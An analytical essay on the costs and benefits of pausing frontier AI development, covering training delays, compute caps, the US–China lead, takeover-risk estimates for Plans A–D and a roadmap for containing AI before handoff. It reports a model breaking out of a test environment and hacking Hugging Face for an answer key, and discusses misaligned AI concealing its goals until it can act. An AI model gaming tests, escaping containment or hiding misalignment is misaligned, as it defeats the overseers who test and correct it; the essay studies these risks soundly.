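A developer that delays one training run postpones its next model's pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from a large amount of text, and changes little else. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed a run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. It continued its other research and could still sell its existing models. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed in Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset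 to Zero* (2026), although the same announcement contained other news.

Withholding a release stops sales of a finished model, but the company can still use it for its own research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) plotted three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November, the last well ahead of anything the company sold. The developer mostly gives up money and customers. Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Competitors gain those customers, but companies that copy by distillation lose because they can't query an unreleased model. A developer that withholds a release can therefore look cautious while its technical lead grows.

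Barring a model from internal research has the opposite effect. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers test each new model for a fixed number of days before they use it for anything else. Research continues with the previous model, and the new one can keep training. annawang chose not to block training too, partly because better methods would accumulate in the meantime and produce a jump once training resumed. The delay gives safety testers time with the model before it can influence its successors, but it also lets any rival without such a rule gain ground.

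Opponents of a pause usually have in mind a halt to all capability research. In the simplest version that the AI Futures Project considers, the government makes companies spend all their compute on serving customers, so they keep their revenue but can't train frontier models. Their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and a company that saw the halt coming could generate training data in advance to use afterwards. Companies would therefore recover some of the lost progress quickly when the halt ended, though the rival has the most to gain until then.

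### Why a six-week delay may cost three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates this effect.

The figure is so low because a pretraining run is only one source of progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Researchers keep improving those algorithms while the run is delayed, and the run then uses the improved versions, so the model is better than it would have been on time.

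Kaplan's data also show that capability can improve a lot without better pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either and scored 137. The best models also don't always need the biggest training runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

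The three-day estimate may be too low, though. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the evaluation group METR, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If pretraining now contributes more to progress, postponing it loses more time, unless the faster improvement comes from algorithmic research that continues during the delay.

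Another reason is that some discoveries give their full benefit only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A company that delays its large run also delays the benefit of such techniques, and perhaps the discovery that they work. Even so, the delay would set the company back by at most six weeks, and by that much only if all its other work had stopped too.

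OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a longer limit of the same kind, under which developers would agree not to push loss below a certain level until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a freeze on loss for a few months would help, but less than other restrictions. Kaplan warns that such a limit might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

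### Compute floors and older assistants

The AI Futures Project estimates delays like these with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. It starts from the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and projects when they will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI then takes over more of the research, and each advance speeds up the next. The simulation models a restriction as a reduction in research inputs, either less compute or a weaker AI assistant.

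Much of the result depends on the forecaster. Kokotajlo (2026) reports that in April 2026 the project's two main forecasts put the Automated Coder in mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own date had become more than a year earlier in three months, partly because one new model impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the ability the milestone required.

*How to pace the US frontier* simulates two restrictions. One requires companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which they must publish. The publication rule is meant to stop companies from using the safety compute for capability research, since they would pay for the work and their competitors would share the results. That leaves 5 percent for capability research. The simulation assumes that the safety research will help capabilities as much as another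 5 percent would, so progress continues as if companies used 10 percent of their compute for capability research.

The illustrative company in Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research, so cutting that share to 10 percent would remove more than five-sixths of the compute for that research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, research would slow to roughly 43 percent of its former speed if the researchers, human and AI, stayed as productive as before, and to roughly 16 percent if labour shrank in proportion to compute, as it might once AI systems did most of the work.

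A percentage limit becomes less restrictive over time, since a tenth of a company's compute grows whenever the company buys more chips. Larsen and Dean estimate that a similar but looser rule, a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In their illustration of a 20 percent cap, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, which would give customers much more capacity.

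The other restriction would let companies use AI for AI research only if the AI finished training at least nine months earlier. A nine-month-old assistant is almost as good as a new one when progress is slow, but far out of date when progress is fast. The rule would therefore slow research only a little early on and much more late in an intelligence explosion, when the project thinks extra time is most valuable. Compute floors, by contrast, gain most of their time at lower levels of capability. The nine-month rule should also worry sceptics less, because they expect AI to improve itself slowly, and if they are right the rule would barely slow research.

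Lifland gives figures for shorter waits, including the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence.

| Wait before a new model may assist research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
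|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays to the later milestones are longer than the waits because a company with a weaker assistant finishes its next model later, and then has to wait again before using that one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14 days inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI starts to build its own successors. If research halted during all six 14-day waits, they would add 84 days. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of that because research continues during the waits with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

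These delays are large compared with the leads they would reduce. The two best American companies are about a month apart on average, so a company that waited 14 days while its rivals didn't could lose half of its lead or nearly all of it. If every American company waited 60 to 90 days, the resulting delay of 3.5 to 5 months would be a large part of the American lead over China, which is four to eight months. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a nine-month rule would postpone white-collar automation by about 15 months. The true figure is probably lower, because the simulated delay grows more slowly than the wait, but it could still exceed the whole American lead unless China slowed down as well.

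### Spillover as a discount

China would probably slow down somewhat during an American pause, because it would have no new American work to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would need about a year to close a lag of four to eight months. On those figures, each month of pause would shorten the American lead by an average of a third to two-thirds of a month.

The discount comes late, however. In Gan's version of the pause budget, with a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, the cost builds up like this:

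| Length of the halt | Lead lost | Average cost per month of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 months | 0.94 |
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 0.83 |
| 6 months | 4.1 months | 0.69 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 0.50 |

The first month of a pause shortens the lead by almost a full month, while the twelfth shortens it by only about a fifth of a month. A short pause therefore reduces the lead by nearly as much time as the pause lasts.

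The project's estimate that catching up would take a whole year is also doubtful, and it gives no calculation to support it. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025, Chinese developers took seven months on average to match a fixed American score, but during that time they could learn from newer American models. For the one-year estimate to be right, losing those newer models would have to add about five months.

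That seems a lot to me<br>

American models that already existed when the halt began would still be on sale, and in the project's simplest version companies would use all their compute to sell them. Chinese companies could keep distilling from these better models until their own were as good.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, implies that China depends far more on American technology. Alexander thinks chip smuggling and theft shrink a gap of four to five years to one to two years. But that estimate covers chips as well as ideas, comes mostly from personal conversations, and starts from a longer lead than anyone has since measured. A government planning a halt would be safer counting on something between the measured lag and a year.

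The AI Futures Project also argues that racing might not preserve the lead. American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign government's hackers, so China might steal superhuman AI right after an American company builds it. A country that slowed down and quickly improved its security could end up further ahead.

Whether slowing down to improve security would preserve a longer lead than racing depends on how likely theft is. Suppose racing produces a six-month lead if nobody steals the model and a one-month lead if China does, while slowing down produces a four-month lead and leaves time to make theft impossible. Racing then gives the longer lead on average only if the chance of theft is below 40 percent. If the extra security only halves the chance of theft, that threshold rises to about 57 percent. The project estimates neither the chance of theft nor how long good security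 would take, so its claim is plausible but untested. Better security also does little against distillation, which requires only a customer's account.

### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most safety laws don't stop research at all. Alexander's essay prices the kind that American legislators were considering in 2025, which would make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. The calculation goes as follows:

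1. Two nonprofits that already ran such tests, METR and Apollo Research, had annual budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million. A big company might pay $25 million for the same work.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth.
3. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about ten times that, or 1 percent.
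4. The next round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent.
5. The United States had about ten times as much compute as China. With training 2 percent more expensive, it could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of ten times.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a drop from a 10-fold to a 9.8-fold advantage shortens the lead by three to six days. Alexander also considers the possibility that ten rules each add 10 percent to the cost of training. Together they would double that cost and shorten the lead by about four to seven months, enough to matter in a close race. By the same conversion, selling China enough advanced chips to cut the American advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead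 by eight to 17 months.

Alexander isn't sure that safety rules slow the United States down relative to China. California's SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. But the calculation covers rules that cost money and can't be applied to rules that make a company wait. A 60-day waiting period might barely change a company's spending but put its research months behind schedule.

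### When a month is worth years

An opponent of pausing can object that calendar time understates what a developer loses by pausing during an intelligence explosion. At the research multipliers in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would lose about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress by halting research for a month in August, and nearly six years by halting for a month in October.

Nothing so extreme had happened by late 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes a METR analysis that estimated Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A month's halt would therefore have set the company back about two months at its 2025 pace. The estimate is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations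 and that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

The cause of the speed-up affects which restriction would slow Anthropic most. METR attributes 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute to keep up with its more productive researchers. If Tadepalli is right, a cap on research compute would slow the company more than METR's figure suggests, and withdrawing its best model would slow it less.

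If a leader pauses, a follower six months behind that retraces its path at the same speed will catch up in six months, whether the leader's multiplier was 2 or 50 when it stopped. But a higher multiplier makes it more dangerous to pause for longer than the lead. At a multiplier of 25, a follower that has caught up moves about two years of ordinary progress ahead in the next month if the leader is still paused. A leader that believes its lead is between four and eight months would therefore have to plan for four. If it paused for eight months and its lead was only four, it could end up more than eight years of ordinary progress behind.

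Time also becomes more useful as AI improves. The AI Futures Project wants progress to be slowest late in the intelligence explosion, partly because smarter AI systems could then help with alignment and government. A developer gets that help only if it can trust the systems enough to keep using them, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain couldn't trust Agent-4.

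## What safety researchers would do with a few months

A pause is worth its cost only if the extra time makes a catastrophe less likely, and few people have put numbers on how much less. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did so in October 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, and therefore by how much time safety researchers get. Charbel Raphael, a critic of the framework, sets out the estimates in a table:

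| Plan | Who holds back | Time for safety work | Chance of this future | Risk of AI takeover in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several countries, by agreement | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company that races | Almost none | 45% | 45% |
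| E | Almost nobody | None | 15% | 75% |

The overall risk is 38 percent when each plan's risk is weighted by how likely that plan is, and more than half of it comes from Plan D. Moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, compared with seven for moving from C to B. So Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

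Time alone can't explain all 25 points, because in Plan C the company's leaders want to use their lead for safety, while in Plan D a small team works with whatever compute it can get. A company with a six-month lead and no interest in using it for safety would still be in Plan D.

Charbel Raphael doubts that the United States could spend one to three years on safety in Plan B while China kept going. Greenblatt replied briefly that the United States could sabotage Chinese AI companies. Charbel Raphael then asked Anthropic's Claude to reconsider the 13 percent, and it answered about 27 percent, though a chatbot's guess is poor evidence. The objection is still a good one, because the measured lead over China is four to eight months, and the government would have to get most of its one to three years by slowing China down.

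### Burning the lead in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with Greenblatt as one of its six authors, turns the plans into a scenario. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and inspect each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It also sketches what might happen if an American president chose differently.

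Kokotajlo describes the alternatives in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In Plan D, the companies race as fast as they can. In Plan C, the United States uses some of its lead over China to work on safety, but it is still racing, so the slowdown is limited to a few months. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects, and Plan S is a complete shutdown. In the stories for Plans B, C and D, the governments may negotiate first, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China check whether it is complying.

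The two versions of Plan C use up different leads. In Greenblatt's version, a company uses up its lead over every competitor, which is currently about a month, less than the two to nine months the plan assumes. In *AI 2040*, the country uses up its longer lead over China.

*AI 2040 Plan C Burn the Lead*, a summary of this branch of the scenario, describes Plan C as better than racing but still bad. It says a few months is probably too short. It adds that even if the resulting superintelligence were reliably aligned, whoever it obeyed would have alarming power, and the risk of a third world war would be too high. More time would help with the first problem but might not help with the other two.

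Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. That is about twice Greenblatt's 7 percent estimate of takeover risk under an international agreement, though "catastrophe" may include more than an AI takeover. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like the scenario it describes happens.

### From 75 percent to 40

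A few weeks after *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project gave a worked example of what a country might gain by slowing down while staying ahead of China. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum allowed risk. The government could raise that limit if China sped up, or lower it if China adopted similar rules.

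In the example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent, falling to around 40 percent with the limit. The project calculates this as an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for three companies.

A monthly limit of 1 percent per company keeps the total risk near 40 percent only if the slowdown takes no extra time. Three companies that each run a 1 percent monthly risk for 18 months create a total risk of about 42 percent, if their risks are independent. If the slowdown added a year, the same limit would allow a total of about 60 percent. To hold the total at 40 percent over those 30 months, the government would have to lower the monthly limit to a little under 0.6 percent.

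The project offers these numbers "for the sake of example". They are judgements, because there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. The project notes that METR's existing risk assessment contains no numerical estimates, although the proposed law would depend on such estimates.

Greenblatt's estimates and the project's example have different levels of risk, but in both, using a lead removes about half of it. In Greenblatt's estimates, the risk falls from 45 percent under Plan D to 20 percent under Plan C, and in the project's example, the strict regime lowers it from 75 percent to 40 percent. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Greenblatt and members of the project work together.

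### How much research fits into a halt

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in a personal capacity, offers a model of why time matters in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. The model separates three abilities. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when safety requires it.

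Safety progress has to stay ahead of capability at every stage. If the next model is six months away and researchers need ten months to learn how to build it safely, the developer needs four more months. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that this still holds when AI systems do the safety research, because they need time too. Anyone who accepts that this situation is realistic but rejects restraint is in effect saying that "our plan is to die".

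AI labour can nonetheless shorten the wait a great deal. If people alone would need W months to do the research, and AI help makes it go m times faster, then the work takes W / m months:

| Research needed, at human speed | AI triples the pace | AI makes it 10 times faster | AI makes it 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| 50 years | 200 months | 60 months | 24 months |

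Kokotajlo thinks a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough, so the true requirement may lie below the first row. Only the five-month case, of the six, fits inside the American lead over China. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain solves the problem in about three months with AI help, a more favourable case than any in the table.

The relevant speed is that of safety research, which may increase by less than the research multiplier. A developer can test whether a new algorithm trains a better model, but a conceptual argument that a superintelligence would remain trustworthy is much harder to check. AI systems may be worse at work that is hard to check.

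### Why the roadmap would stop late

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, his co-author on *AI 2040*, wrote a roadmap for a company in Plan C. They assume that the company leads its competitors by one to 12 months and that its leaders, though still biased towards going ahead, will accept a delay of several months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reorganises their advice, which they call a very rough draft.

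Their default is to keep going until AI systems are capable enough to take over both capability research and ongoing safety work. The company then stops making its AI generally more capable and spends the halt trying to make the existing systems trustworthy and correcting particular weaknesses in how they do safety research. If that succeeds, it goes on to handoff, the point at which people let AI systems manage further AI development, including strategic decisions.

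The case for stopping late is that researchers get more done in each month of the pause. If the company can pause for five months, it gets 15 months' worth of safety research by stopping when AI has tripled the pace of that work, and more than ten years' worth by waiting until the pace is 25 times normal. Waiting also lets researchers study systems closer to the ones that worry them.

Waiting makes sense only if the company survives it. The distillation points out that the roadmap assumes, without saying so, that with good containment the danger before this threshold is low compared with the danger after it. Greenblatt and Larsen do accept some risk of losing control in the earlier stages to gain more time before handoff. They are betting heavily that the company can contain AI systems that can already do most of its research.

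Safety researchers wouldn't normally wait for AI beyond the threshold, because they expect human understanding to become the bottleneck. Smarter systems might produce research faster, but the company would have to hold them back until people understood the research well enough to know it was right. The researchers would go beyond the threshold if the company could reliably contain the smarter systems and get useful work from them, or had strong assurance that the systems weren't scheming. In Plan D, a safety team that can't stop the company might have to leave some of its work until the AI is more capable.

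Three circumstances would justify stopping or slowing earlier:

- The company can't contain AI systems all the way up to the threshold. Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen think that pressing on might be the lesser risk.
- The lead is long enough for an early halt and a late one. They think this unlikely in Plan C.
- Security is poor, and China advances mainly by using stolen American models and algorithms. An early slowdown then costs almost nothing, because it slows China as well.

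The last of these may be the most relevant to the United States, because Chinese developers seem to gain so much from American work. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that American companies in this position might match the pace China would set by default, either all the way to handoff or up to the threshold, where they would halt. But this approach also requires good coordination among the American companies.

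A plan to stop late is also easy to abandon. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to pass the threshold too quickly and then keep people nominally in charge for too long. They think handoff would happen without anyone deciding on it, as people became too slow to follow what the AI systems were doing. They would prefer a company to measure when it reaches the threshold and then make a deliberate choice.

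### What the rest of the lead is for

The roadmap has the company spend most of its lead on the halt but keep some for after handoff. The AI systems then in charge still have to build safe successors, and a competitor that skips the precautions can build successors faster.

Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival that progresses at the same speed. It halts for four months, leaving it two months ahead. After handoff, its AI systems work carefully and progress at 80 percent of the rival's speed. The rival gains a fifth of a month every month, so it needs ten months to catch up. If the company had halted for all six months, the rival would take the lead as soon as work resumed.

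Those ten months are useful only if something changes before they run out. If the safety tax is low by then, the company can give its safe methods to competitors, who would have little reason to refuse. If the tax is still high, competitors in a hurry won't use them, and the company can only try to outrun its competitors, persuade governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. AI 2040 objects to Plan C partly because each of these options gives the company or its AI systems a great deal of power over other people.

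Greenblatt and Larsen would also use AI labour before handoff to gain more time. AI systems could design ways to verify an international agreement, look for secret data centres, or produce demonstrations that convince governments of the danger. They could also develop weapons to help a country keep its lead, although that would be dangerous if the AI took control of the weapons. Using a few months this way might turn a Plan C into a Plan B or even a Plan A, but it would take AI labour away from alignment.

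Another way to avoid deferring to AI systems would be to scan and emulate human brains, so that people could think as fast as the AIs. The roadmap gives a very uncertain estimate that, with powerful AI and an enormous budget, this would take three to five years, which is longer than any lead in Plan C.

### Letting a rival overtake

A company could also stop building stronger models and let its competitors overtake it. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation". The company would put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whoever reached handoff first. Stopping would also show governments and competitors that its fears were serious.

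The obvious weakness is that a competitor might ignore the research or use it badly. Greenblatt and Larsen take this possibility seriously but warn that it is convenient for a company to believe. They think chief executives are very unlikely to accept being overtaken, but find it quite plausible that people will later see doing so as obviously right.

In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country rushes and gets to superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country therefore lowers the risk by dropping out of the race if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that its rival will slow down too. At exactly one in five, the average risk is 50 percent, the same as for rushing. A country that also fears living under its rival's rule would want better odds before dropping out.

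If a rival is sure to continue, dropping out can reduce risk only through safety research shared with that rival. In the same example, the research would have to lower the rival's risk by more than ten points for dropping out to be the safer choice. Whether a company could achieve that depends on how willing its competitors are to use methods that slow them down.

### How quickly the risk falls

People who disagree about pausing often make different assumptions about how risk changes with time. Greenblatt's estimates imply a curve that falls steeply in the first months and then flattens. At the midpoint of each range, Plan C provides 5.5 months, Plan B 24 and Plan A 120. Risk falls by seven points as the time roughly quadruples from C to B, and by another six as it increases fivefold from B to A. Each doubling of the time therefore removes about three points.

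A curve of that kind is reasonable if nobody knows even to within a factor of ten how much research alignment needs, because going from one month to two would then prevent about as many failures as going from one year to two. But it suggests that time accounts for only part of the 25-point gap between Plans D and C. At three points per doubling, stretching a halt from one month to 5.5 would lower the risk by only about seven points, so much of the gap would come from leaders' willingness to act.

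Kokotajlo's curve stays high for longer. He told 80,000 Hours that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with expert-level AI help, and that it will probably take more than a year. The interviewer asked why companies couldn't just fix problems as they appeared, as OpenAI could after a recent case in which one of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. Kokotajlo replied that the dangerous failures are those that don't appear. A capable AI that knows it is misaligned may hide this until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't simply test for the problem and try again.

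He also expects several interruptions on the way to superintelligence. Developers may have to stop, reassess and restart training with a different design, and each delay adds to the total. The risk would fall sharply only after researchers had human-level AI systems they could trust. He finds it plausible that researchers with a billion such systems, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve the rest in a few years. This is compatible with the project's figure of 40 percent after a well-used year or so, because 40 percent is still far from a solution.

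Even supporters of a long slowdown don't think more time always helps. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains that the plan aims for about a decade because the total risk would fall for years and then start to rise. Agreements break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might build a superintelligence in secret, although by the plan's estimate this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let much smaller groups do the same, while nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible throughout.

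Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes that more time for safety research would hardly reduce the risk while developers keep to their present methods. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that its Plan A would work as written. He expects people who work with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should push on to superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to it.

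This objection is different from saying that alignment needs more research than can be done in a few months. Faster AI labour brings a solution closer even if alignment needs 50 years of work, but if researchers can't tell a correct solution from a convincing mistake, it only brings them to the mistake sooner. A halt that reassured the company could then be worse than one that alarmed it, because the company would go on to handoff with more confidence than it should have.

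Whether months can be worth years therefore depends heavily on how well people can check the work. Greenblatt and Larsen think careful tests on less dangerous systems will probably reveal enough to make handoff a reasonable gamble in a bad situation, though they don't claim it would be safe. Their roadmap says that a misaligned takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 percent takeover risk that Greenblatt gave for Plan C nine months earlier.

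Carlsmith favours preparing to restrain AI development but doesn't think safety researchers should largely give up technical work to campaign for it. He thinks learning how to build trustworthy AI researchers is very worthwhile even if alignment is hard. He also warns that restraint could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments, and that these harms might sometimes outweigh the benefits even when substantial misalignment risk remains.

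Soares does see one way a slowdown could help. It might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full shutdown, which he thinks has a chance. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games on AI races. Kokotajlo says the players representing the United States and China quite often agree to shut AI down, but by then it is usually too late.

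## Whether a lead of months decides the outcome

A lead of a few months brings lasting power only if it first becomes a large gap in capability. The leader must then use that gap to gain power it can keep after the rival catches up.

### How a few months become a large gap

Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability exactly three months after the leader. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every two weeks, three months contain six and a half doublings, and the leader is about 90 times as capable.

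| Capability doubles every | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 times | 90 times | 8,200 times |

Capability here has to mean something countable, such as effective compute, which treats a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought estimates that a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027* would be a factor of about a million in effective compute. That might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Millionfold growth in six months implies a doubling about every nine days, so even the one-month lead typical of American companies would be a factor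 of ten.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that the answer depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another starts. If it takes years or decades, several projects will probably get there at about the same time. At speeds in between, the result depends on when progress is fastest.

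In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. It needs only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project six months ahead of its rival finishes in month 12, before the rival reaches the crossover in month 15.

The same result holds for any lead longer than the three-month fast phase. A rival one month behind would reach the crossover in month 10 and superintelligence in month 13, so most of its fast phase would overlap with the leader's. On these numbers, the American lead over China of four to eight months could be decisive, but the typical lead of one American company over another would be too short.

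### What keeps the gap from growing

These figures assume that each developer's progress comes from its own work. Daniel Kokotajlo once overlooked how much depends on this assumption. In 2019 he argued that a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have taken over the world at any time since the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

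In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument after finding that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 36 ideas that the follower lacks, and both learn 12 new ones a year, mostly from public research, so the leader is three years ahead. If public research then speeds up tenfold, both learn 120 ideas a year, and 36 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 360 such ideas.

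Kokotajlo compares the two developers to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows while the gap in time stays at three seconds. If a strong wind pushes both, the distance barely changes and the gap in time shrinks.

The outcome depends on how much of the acceleration happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start would probably have enough. Today's leading companies fit this scenario better than those of 2019 did, because they use unreleased models to build the next ones. But distillation still gives followers some of the benefit.

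Gan's model of spillover, used earlier to estimate catch-up times, assumes that a follower copies more as it falls further behind. Bostrom doubts that this always holds, because a developer that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the equipment to use them. Even a follower that can see all of the leader's work may need many months to switch to a better approach.

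Diminishing returns would also narrow the gap, by slowing the leader before the follower. Suppose a leader is three months and a factor of 90 ahead when its progress slows from a doubling every two weeks to one every six months. If the follower slows only when it reaches the same level, it gets there three months later, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 1.4. The leader has those three months to use its advantage. A shortage of compute for experiments could slow the leader even sooner.

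A leader with more compute can also lengthen its lead in time. If the leader's capability doubles every two weeks and that of a follower 13 weeks behind doubles every three, then over the next 12 weeks the lead grows to 17 weeks and the capability gap grows from a factor of 90 to about 360. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain regains its lead in a similar way, by using its competitors' chips.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

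An economy could turn better AI into lasting power without a war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson starts from ordinary growth, where a country with eight times another's output keeps that ratio if both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

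Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times the economy's current size, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose a group of countries with 60 percent of world output starts out growing at 3.3 percent a year and stops trading with the rest, which start at 2.2 percent:

| Year | Group's output | Everyone else's output | Group's share |
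|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Output becomes infinite in year 30, so the equation can apply only until physical limits slow growth down.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried this alone, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It would first need more than half of world output. Davidson finds that plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. But Britain's rise took generations and never brought it close to half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

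Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. Davidson's biggest doubt is whether it could keep other countries from copying that technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies could earn a great deal by putting their systems to work there. For example, competing American companies might help German workers build advanced robots in German factories, which Germany could then tax and learn from. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales.

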